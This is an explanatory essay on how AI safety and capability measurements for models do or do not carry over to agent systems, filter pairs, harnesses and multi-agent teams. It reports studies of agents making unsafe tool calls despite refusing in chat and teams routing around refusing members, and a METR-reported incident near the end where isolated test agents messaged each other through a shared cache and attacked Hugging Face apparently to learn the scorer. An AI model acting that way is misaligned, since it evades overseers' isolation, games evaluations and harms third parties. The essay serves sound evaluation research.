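Anyone who describes the quality of a machine-learning product also has to decide what each property belongs to. ISO/IEC 9126-1, the older standard for software quality, distinguishes external attributes, which belong to the product, from internal attributes, which belong to intermediate results such as a design or source code. Crnkovic and colleagues point out that one internal attribute may affect several external ones. In machine learning, the training data and the trained model are both intermediate results.

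A team might report that 5 per cent of a telephone service's training recordings have a regional accent, that the model misunderstands 20 per cent of callers with that accent, and that the service fails 2 per cent of them because it passes unclear calls to a human operator. All three figures concern how well the product serves these callers, but the first is a property of the training data, the second of the model, and the third of the whole service. If the company removes the operators, the first two figures stay the same, while the third could rise to 20 per cent.

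## Refusal behaviour as a property of a model and of a system

A company that builds an agent for a bank can often find a published refusal rate for the agent's model, but it needs the refusal rate of the agent itself. It can calculate that only if it knows what else the rate depends on. Even for the model alone, the rate depends on the mix of requests, because it is an average over a stated set of harmful requests, and a model may refuse some kinds much more often than others.

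Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, a simulated bank ledger, a payment tool and a rule against transferring more than $1,000 at once. They tested five kinds of request, which differed in wording and context. Llama 3.1 broke the rule, or tried to, for 12 per cent of requests of one kind (call it A) and 85 per cent of another (B). For Mistral 7B, the figures were 18 and 76 per cent. If a share *h* of requests is of kind A and the rest are of kind B, Llama's overall violation rate is

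*h* × 12% + (1 − *h*) × 85%.

| Share of kind A | Share of kind B | Violations, Llama 3.1 | Violations, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| 20% | 80% | 70% | 64% |

Llama's rate more than doubles as kind B grows from 20 to 80 per cent of requests, although the model, the tool and the rule stay the same. The ranking of the two models also changes, though the differences between them are small compared with the measurement uncertainty.

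Refusal therefore depends on usage, and a supplier can publish a separate rate for each kind of request, much as Hamlet and colleagues proposed for reliability. Buyers can then weight the rates by their own mix of requests, once they have worked out what reaches the model after the harness has added to those requests. Refusal is harder to deal with than ordinary reliability because someone who wants a harmful request carried out may keep trying, whereas few people search for documents that will crash their word processor. The mix then drifts towards the kinds of request that the model handles worst. A bank that expects determined misuse should plan for a rate near 85 per cent rather than any of the averages in the table.

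### Two filters and what they both miss

Developers often add filters, which are programs that check each request and block it if it seems harmful. Suppose a product with two filters receives 1,000 harmful requests, and each filter misses 100 of them. A request gets through only if both filters miss it.

As with spare components, the result depends on how often the two fail together. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent can jointly miss anywhere from 0 per cent, if they miss entirely different requests, to 10 per cent, if they miss the same ones. They miss 1 per cent, or 10 of the 1,000, only if their misses are independent. In general, if the filters miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful requests, the share *m*₁₂ that both miss satisfies

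max(0, *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1) ≤ *m*₁₂ ≤ min(*m*₁, *m*₂).

Independence is unlikely, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 requests are easy and each filter misses 2 per cent of them, while 100 are hard and each filter misses 82 per cent of those. Each filter still misses 18 + 82 = 100 requests. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the number that gets past both is about

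900 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.82² ≈ 0.4 + 67.2 ≈ 68.

That is nearly seven times the 10 that an engineer would get by multiplying the two published rates. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in separately written programs, which failed together more often than independence would imply. Filters trained on the same examples might share even more of their misses.

The rule for combining the filters also matters. Some developers may prefer to block a request only if both filters flag it, to avoid blocking harmless ones. A harmful request then gets through if either filter misses it, so the combined miss rate is between 10 and 20 per cent (19 per cent if the misses are independent). If each filter wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless requests, requiring both flags blocks at most 5 per cent of them, while requiring only one blocks 5 to 10 per cent.

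Refusal by a pair of filters is thus not directly composable. Even with the architecture included, the engineer can calculate only a range. An exact figure also requires knowing which requests each filter misses, just as an exact memory total requires knowing which components share a library. Suppliers could test their filters on a common set of requests and publish the result for each request. A buyer could then count the requests that both filters missed, though the count would hold only for a similar mix of requests.

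### Giving the model tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's refusals in chat carry over when it can act by calling tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in 768 groups of three. The prompts in each group made much the same request, one in an ordinary chat, one with tools available, and one with tools and more pressure in the wording. Half of the groups contained harmful requests. A program checked every tool call against 20 rules, which covered problems such as demands for protected data and missing approvals.

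The table gives the results for five open models on the 384 harmful requests, using the ordinary wording with tools. The last column counts only requests that the model had refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Led to an unsafe tool call | Led to an unsafe call despite refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
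| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

A model's refusal rate in chat is, on its own, a poor guide to how safely it behaves as an agent. Qwen3 refused 289 of the harmful requests in chat, but 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call once it had tools. If its refusals had carried over, at most the 25 per cent of requests it had not refused would have led to unsafe calls. The actual share was more than twice that. Llama 3.1 refused almost exactly as often in chat but made about half as many unsafe calls.

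A low figure in the last column can partly reflect infrequent tool use rather than good judgement, as it does for Command R. The model called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama 3.1. Some of its apparent safety might disappear if a developer improved its tool use.

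The instructions in the harness also changed the results. With neutral instructions, Gemma 3 made unsafe calls for 25 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat, but explicit safety reminders reduced this to 3 per cent. The same reminders reduced Qwen3's rate only from 63 to 39 per cent. So a developer cannot assume that either a refusal rate or the effect of a safety instruction will carry over from one model to another.

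Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Only the prompts for the setting with tools mentioned particular tools, not the chat prompts, so the wording changed along with the tools. The results show a difference between the two settings, but not how much of it is due to the tools themselves.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model than the one in the table, the same harmful requests both in a chat and in an agent format. The agent format added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and specifications of the available tools. The model refused 58 per cent of the requests in the chat and 3 per cent in the agent format.

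To find out which addition was responsible, they scored how clearly the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning none. The score was 0.93 in chat, with or without the role. It fell to 0.89 with the tool instructions and to 0.74 with the tool specifications. Padding the chat with harmless text to the same length lowered it only to 0.92, so length did not explain the drop.

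Developers normally write tool specifications in a rigid, code-like format. Rewriting them as ordinary text with the same content raised the score from 0.74 to 0.89. Replacing the meaningful words with nonsense but keeping the format raised it only to 0.78. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that models may have learned during training to associate this format with taking action.

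Their remedy changes the architecture and leaves the model alone. Before the agent acts, the same model reads the request alongside a plain-text description of the tools and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If so, the harness blocks the tools and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise the agent proceeds with the usual specifications. They tested this on 176 harmful requests from another benchmark with four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini:

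| Design | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Agent with no added check | 23.8% |
| Safety check with the usual tool specifications | 45.0% |
| Safety check with plain-text tool descriptions | 70.6% |

Adding a check accounts for 21 points of the improvement, and changing the format accounts for another 26. Contrary to the average, GPT-5.4 mini refused more harmful requests when the check used the usual specifications (66 per cent) than when it used plain text (57 per cent), though it also handled far fewer harmless requests correctly. Because the benchmark contained as many harmless requests as harmful ones, the reported accuracy figures imply that the plain-text design reduced the share of harmless requests handled correctly from about 98 to 89 per cent across the four models.

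Both groups also looked for a cause inside the models. Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models. Restoring the signal to its chat level stopped 13 to 90 per cent of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. The weakened signal is at most part of the explanation.

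### A large study with small average effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Gringras collected 62,808 responses from six leading models of February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and analysed 60,112 of them. The models answered the same questions directly and in three harnesses. The tool harness let the model reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the critic harness, a second copy of the model criticised a draft answer. The splitting harness divided each question into parts, had the model answer them in separate calls and combined the results.

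| Way of answering | Safe answers | Change from direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| Tool harness | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic harness | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Splitting harness | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Part of the loss in the splitting harness came from the format of the questions. Most were multiple choice, and the harness usually dropped the answer options when it passed the parts on. When Gringras restored the options in a smaller test, four of five models recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

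A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions. On the safety tests and a general knowledge test, the format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two versions also needed different scoring methods. A harness that forwarded the whole question made almost no difference. With multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct both with and without it. With open questions, the counts were 837 with the harness and 843 without.

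However, these averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On questions that tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the splitting harness lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average over five models moved by 0.4 points, so it is almost useless to anyone deploying either of those two.

Stronger models probably do not explain by themselves why the typical effect was so much smaller than in the other studies. The three models in the study with the lowest direct scores changed by between −2.8 and +2.4 points in the tool harness, so weaker models did not suffer a large loss there either. Among the five open models, the gap did not track model size. Pan and colleagues found that the newer models they tested refused more often as agents than the older ones, at around 40 per cent compared with 5 and 11 per cent, but they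 compared chat and agent behaviour only for Llama 3.1 8B.

The tools are a better explanation. A model can't use a calculator to carry out a harmful request, whereas the agents in the other studies could retrieve records or move money. The tool harness also appears to have handled tool calls as ordinary text, which would have avoided the code-like specifications that weakened refusal the most in the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B.

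The measure differed too. Only 125 of the 2,617 test questions called for a refusal, and most of the others concerned bias, truthfulness or sycophancy. The refusal test mixed those 125 harmful requests with 375 harmless ones that the model should answer. A harness that makes a model refuse less often can therefore raise the combined score while the model complies with more harmful requests. With the splitting harness, the average score on this test rose by 8.4 points, but Llama 4 refused 104 of the 125 harmful requests, down from 118.

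The method of identifying refusals can matter as much as the harness. On the refusal test, Gringras used another language model to judge whether each response was a refusal. Searching for keywords instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The small average effects are therefore compatible with a large drop in refusals among agents that can do harm. This is still an inference, because the studies used different models and requests. A direct test would give the same models the same harmful requests in chat, with harmless tools, and with tools that could carry out the requests.

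### When one agent in a team refuses

When a product uses several agents, how often it refuses depends on whose refusal counts. If five agents work on a task and each would refuse it 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a team that stops whenever anyone refuses will refuse 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent of the time. If the rest can carry on without the agents that refuse, the team refuses only when all five do, or 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2 per cent of the time. Copies of one model may well agree more often than independent agents would. If they always agree, the team refuses 30 per cent of the time under either rule.

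Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, observed something close to the second rule. They built simulated consulting firms whose agents exchanged emails and wrote proposals for clients. They based ten scenarios on conduct that US regulators had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed their contributions to agents still participating. The final proposal was then less likely to be a refusal than if a single agent had done the whole job.

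Fewer refusals explain only part of the difference in behaviour. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than the firms' proposals, on a scale from 1 to 7. After Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. A language model scored the proposals, but human raters who read 74 of them also rated the firms' work as less ethical. In the transcripts, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethical concerns, while single agents could see the whole problem.

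The gap depends on the model. It almost disappeared with Opus 4.5, a later version, in the consulting scenarios and in one of two software tasks, but it did not shrink in the other software task. Two GPT models showed no general gap. A developer therefore cannot assume that a team behaves worse than its members, or that the gap has a particular size.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, examined the software tasks more closely, using five Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. If the program treats *n* of the 100 test patients, the average cost is

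$500 + $35 × *n*.

Even a perfect program could catch only half of the 28 patients with sepsis within the budget, which covers 14. Catching 27 would raise the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

A team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than a single agent on each safety measure.

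| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same team will do on another, and a good result from the single agent is even weaker evidence.

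Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. Each programmer on a team was responsible for one module, and often nobody ran the finished program on real patient data. An agent on a team that noticed missed cases was more likely than a single agent to ignore them, explain them away or leave them to someone else. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference was only 4 points among runs that matched on whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

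This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, and that share was not statistically clear.

Group chats and reviews by other agents helped only in some cases, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any module. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents or above it. On the news task, it closed most of the gap for four models but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points behind.

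The two parts seem to work differently. The safety lead restored testing and repair, while the document hardly affected either and probably made the agents more cautious in their own modules. More caution can cost money in this task, since a program that treats every patient catches every case but costs $4,000 per patient.

Teams can also go wrong when their members serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. The group as a whole fared worse with teams in every setting.

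In one setting, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so a routine patient had to be moved to make room for each of them. When the facts about each urgent patient arrived over several calls, a single Opus 5 agent succeeded in 85 per cent of cases and a team of agents in 70 per cent. For 80 per cent of the patients whom the team failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was not usually the reason for the failure.

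Adding a connection between agents could even lower the success rate. Opus 5 teams whose agents could message one another succeeded in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for teams without messaging, which could still read shared patient notes. This comparison covers the clinic scenarios that both kinds of team ran. When clearly instructed to book urgent patients and to act on information from any caller, the messaging teams succeeded in 95 per cent of cases, above the single agent's 84 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues found that each setting needed its own remedy.

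None of these results is a refusal rate for a team, since the sepsis study counts patients and the clinic study counts appointments. But in both studies, changing the division of work changed the outcome while the models stayed the same, so safe behaviour in these teams is at least architecture-related.

### Refusing and preventing harm

The consulting agent refused, but its colleagues stopped emailing it and the firm wrote the proposal anyway. Refusing one request does not necessarily prevent harm, because harm depends on everything that happens afterwards.

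In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that an adversary can combine two individually safe models to carry out misuse that neither accomplishes reliably alone, according to Srinivasan and colleagues' summary. In Charpentier and Chandy's terms, being hard to misuse is not a universal property, because two parts can both have it while the whole does not. The models may also come from different companies, in which case neither company can test the combination the adversary builds or observe the whole task.

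A system can also prevent harm when the model does not refuse. Yu and colleagues ran their payment experiment in two versions, one that blocked prohibited transfers and one that let them through. For one kind of request, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82 per cent of cases with the block in place, and the block stopped those attempts. Without the block, it completed prohibited transfers in 41 per cent of cases. Completed transfers measure what the whole system allows, whereas attempts measure how the model behaves in its harness. A bank that counted only completed transfers might attribute the block's effect to the model and remove the block in a later version.

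The same experiment shows why a chat test cannot replace either count. Without a payment tool, neither model could transfer anything, so the test could only check what they wrote. Llama 3.1 never wrote anything that broke the rule, but Mistral 7B did so for up to 18 per cent of some kinds of request.

Another difference is that only one of the two properties depends on the state of the surroundings. A refusal test uses a fixed set of requests that its makers have already labelled harmful. In a hospital, the same request for a patient's record may be proper from the treating doctor and harmful from a stranger. Suppose that strangers send 100 such requests to an agent in each of two hospitals, and it refuses 90 in both, a refusal rate of 90 per cent. The other ten may reveal nothing in the first hospital, where the database requires a doctor's login before releasing a record, but they release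 ten records to strangers in the second, where the database gives the agent any record it requests.

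## Capability, and the step from "the model cannot" to "the system cannot"

The hospital's agent could release records to strangers only because the database let it read them. A system's capabilities, like its refusals, therefore depend partly on things outside the model. If the harness, a tool or another agent can supply what the model lacks, a test showing that the model cannot do something dangerous does not establish that the product cannot. In 2026, several research groups measured how much the harness changes what a model can do, and their results appear at first to conflict.

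### One model in several harnesses

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tried 139 questions three times in each harness. In the simplest harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third makes the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

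Opus 4.7 answered 56 per cent of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. The strongest Anthropic model had the largest gap in the study, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

That figure leaves out attempts that ended in a technical error on Anthropic's side, which mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points, and the largest gap in the study is 23 points, for the small model Haiku 4.5 on the easier questions. ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two harnesses shared the same tools and helped Opus by about the same amount, so the tools may explain much of the gap. The comparison is cleaner for Gemini, which had the same tools both times and answered 86 per cent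 of the harder questions when it planned first and 75 per cent with the three roles.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found smaller differences. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for an agent to repair, in three harnesses that programmers use. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, and they shorten the conversation when it grows too long. Four of the models attempted up to 445 tasks, which allowed twelve pairwise comparisons of harnesses. In eight of these, Liu and Han could rule out with 90 per cent confidence a difference of more than 5 points.

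OpenCode did worse than the other harnesses in one exception and better in the other. With Qwen3.8-27B, its solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its solve rate was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the large set. A limit on response length probably explains part of the gap with Qwen. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. OpenCode ended 34 trials this way, and 33 of them failed.

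The choice of harness often affected cost more than the number of tasks solved. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, without clearly solving more tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was only 8 per cent.

### Why researchers need to run the same thing twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model in the same harness can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han used this variation as a baseline for comparison. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks typically had outcomes that differed between two runs.

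| What changed between the runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

A researcher who ran each harness once would have seen about six tasks change and might have attributed the change to the harness. A single run can be misleading even with many tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another on the first run. On the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap by the usual test. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

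Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five. Many published gains are smaller than 13 points, and most of them come from single runs.

Some gaps are still too large for this explanation. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested newer models on 63 hard command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4, counting one run per task:

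| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% |
| PI | 30% | 60% |

Claude solved 17 more tasks in OpenHands than in PI. If reruns change 13 per cent of outcomes here too, they would change about 8 of the 63, so chance would not produce a gap of 17 even if every change went the same way. The rate may be higher on this benchmark, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. A company would choose Claude if it compared the two models in OpenHands, but GPT if it compared them in PI.

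Li and colleagues traced some of these differences to small design choices. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 of its runs on two benchmarks hung on a command that never finished. GPT set its own limits on most commands, so a default limit in the harness mattered less for it. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit.

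### When the harness matters

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient records, and repeated everything three times. The model accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in scores and the harness for 12 per cent. Another 12 per cent came from the pairing, because some harnesses suited some models better than others, and the remaining 18 per cent came from differences between repeated runs.

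On two of the four kinds of task, the harness mostly affected whether the model delivered an answer at all, and had little effect on the quality of its medical answers. In eight of ten comparisons, scores on the questions that the model answered in every harness differed by 2 to 6 points between harnesses, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points.

The effect of a harness also depends on the type of task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a more elaborate harness, using ten models of varying strength. When the task was to repair known faults, the benefit of OpenCode shrank as the models improved. On open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, stronger models gained more because weaker ones could not use the extra features reliably.

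This partly reconciles the studies. Liu and Han's repair tasks suit a strong model with a command line, whereas Starace's questions often require finding something on the web, so a different search tool can change which ones the system can answer. Similar, well-built harnesses will probably differ only slightly on familiar tasks. Large differences appear when a harness lacks a tool, hangs, or stops the model too soon.

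A system's capability also depends on its environment. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had internet access, and in 71 per cent of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published repair from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the connection. The early scores were worthless as a measure of programming skill, though they accurately measured what an agent with internet access could get done. Capability therefore depends on almost every input on the classification's list: the model's abilities, the architecture, the mix of tasks and the environment.

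### Predicting how a team will do

Can an engineer calculate the capability of several agents from measurements of one? Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came closer to this than the harness studies did. They tested nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together.
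- Debating agents exchange messages with one another.
- Coordinated agents report to a lead agent that divides the work and checks it.
- Hybrid teams have a lead agent and also let the others talk among themselves.

A few combinations were unavailable, which left 260 configurations. All had the same tools and instructions, and a whole team could produce only as much text as a single agent. The table compares a single agent with a coordinated team, with results averaged over the models.

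| Kind of task | Single agent | Coordinated team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The worst result came from independent agents in Minecraft, which succeeded in only 17.0 per cent of tasks, a rate 70.0 per cent below the single agent's. For software repair and command-line work, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so any single score could be off by about 20 points.

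The two extremes have a plausible explanation. In financial analysis, one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news, and a lead agent can combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft means taking a few steps in a fixed order. One team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do both at once. Every team had a fixed text budget, so the messages between agents left less text for the task itself.

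Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score. Its inputs include a general rating of the model, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as messages per turn. For configurations left out of the fitting, the equation had an *R*² of 0.373. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average score every time. The typical error, compared with always guessing the average, is

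√(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.79,

so the equation reduces it by only about a fifth. A much simpler version, with the model's rating and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360. The measures of coordination added almost nothing.

Yet the equation picked the best of the five arrangements for 87 per cent of the configurations left out, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. It can predict scores inaccurately and still pick the best arrangement if it ranks them in the right order. For example, if three arrangements actually score 35, 55 and 63 per cent and the equation predicts 50, 60 and 65, it picks the right one even though its first prediction is 15 points too high. Like ABB's reliability model, the equation is better for ranking than for predicting exact values.

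Engineers expect more of a composition function. The substation team predicted average delays to within about half a per cent from separate measurements of the components. Kim and colleagues' equation can be used only after someone has built and run agents, because it needs the single agent's score on the same kind of task and coordination measures from running teams. The 87 per cent also applies only to benchmarks represented in the data used to fit the equation, and Kim and colleagues describe its prediction of scores on new kinds of task as limited.

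The developer of an ordinary product may only need to choose a good arrangement, but a safety evaluator also needs to know how often that arrangement would succeed at a dangerous task. A coordinated team could be the best of five arrangements whether it succeeds 1 per cent of the time or 60 per cent.

### The argument from inability

An inability claim says that a model or system cannot perform a stated dangerous task. Evaluators can test the model, but the developer releases a system, so the argument has to get from one to the other:

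1. The model failed the task under strong testing.
2. The deployed system is the one that the argument assumes.
3. Nothing in that system supplies what the model lacked.

Therefore the system cannot do the task.

The reasoning is sound if the premises are true. But an evaluator may have trouble establishing any of them.

### Whether the model really failed

The results for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models in *MedicalHarness*, show how badly test results can mislead an evaluator. The tasks included 24 hospital administration tasks in a web browser, such as resolving a denied insurance claim. The model attempted each of these three times in each of five harnesses. It failed all 216 attempts across three of the harnesses. An evaluator who saw only those failures and treated the attempts as independent could have said with 95 per cent confidence that the model's success rate was below 1.4 per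 cent. But the same model succeeded in 26 per cent of its attempts in the Claude Code harness.

The statistics were correct for the harnesses tested but did not apply to the other one. In Codex, one of the three harnesses with no successes, the model processed about 0.1 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, compared with 4.1 million in Claude Code, and passed none of the intermediate checks. This was a warning sign, because the model seems to have stopped almost immediately. Strong testing therefore includes finding out why each attempt failed. A wrong answer after a thorough attempt is much stronger evidence of inability than an attempt that hung, hit a length limit or stopped after two steps.

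Wang and colleagues also built a harness whose parts they could switch off one at a time. With every part on, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 44 per cent of the browser tasks. Without the part that summarises older text, the conversation exceeded the available space in 67 of 72 attempts, and the success rate fell to about 5 per cent. Testing only the reduced harness would have missed most of what the model could do.

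Rare successes are another difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds, on average, once in 1,000 attempts. A test with 100 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of showing no successes. But if someone runs 1,200 independent copies, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. An average score does not show this possibility, and for some dangerous tasks one success is enough.

### Whether the system is the one on paper

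In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended every agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway.

The agents could all install software from the same internal repository, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Some noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages by creating folders in its cache. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

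METR concluded that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the others. OpenAI was nominally running a large number of single-agent systems, but many of the agents worked as one large team, so a correct claim about what a single agent could not do would have been little help in judging what the team could not do.

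The software repository was an overlooked connection between the agents, like the physical connections that Rushby warned can survive partitioning. In an architecture diagram, an engineer would probably have drawn it supplying software to each agent, with no line between agents.

METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They used those transcripts, not a controlled comparison, to judge what single agents could not have done. The case also involved a test, not a released product. In one respect this makes it more relevant to inability claims, because evaluators collect their evidence in similar environments.

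The system can also change after the test. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses get more than two new versions a day, mostly with changes to their instructions, tools and handling of long conversations. An evaluator who tested last month's version may have tested a different system from the one customers now use.

### Whether the parts can combine

Even if the tests were strong and the architecture is exactly as drawn, two agents may each lack something that the other has. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents this problem with a hypergraph. An arrow in an ordinary graph starts from one point, so it can show that capability *a* is enough to gain *b*. An arrow in a directed hypergraph can start from several points at once, so it can show that gaining *b* takes both *a* and *c*.

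Spera's example has three capabilities and one rule:

{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*.

Here *f* is forbidden, and the rule says that anyone with both *u*₁ and *u*₂ can reach it. In a hospital, *u*₁ might be reading patients' records, *u*₂ sending messages to outsiders, and *f* leaking a record. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything that an agent can reach from *A* by applying the rules until they produce nothing new. Then

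cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁},
cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂},
cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

Each agent is safe alone, but the pair can reach *f*. This proves Spera's theorem that joining two safe sets of capabilities does not always give a safe set.

The problem cannot arise if every rule has a single input. In that case,

cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*),

so a pair of agents can reach only what one of them could already reach. In Charpentier and Chandy's terms, reaching nothing forbidden is then a universal property, and a single rule with two inputs can make it stop being one.

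Spera says that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He works for a company, Minerva CQ, and the paper mentions a provisional patent on its methods for checking systems, so he has a commercial interest in persuading people that component tests are not enough. This doesn't affect the theorem, which anyone can check quickly, but it is a reason to examine the rest of the paper more closely.

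Another of the paper's theorems, that an agent gains less from a new capability when it already has more, is false. In the three-capability example, adding *u*₁ to an agent with nothing gives it one capability, but adding *u*₁ to an agent that already has *u*₂ gives it two, *u*₁ and *f*. The paper's methods that rely on diminishing gains therefore lose their guarantee.

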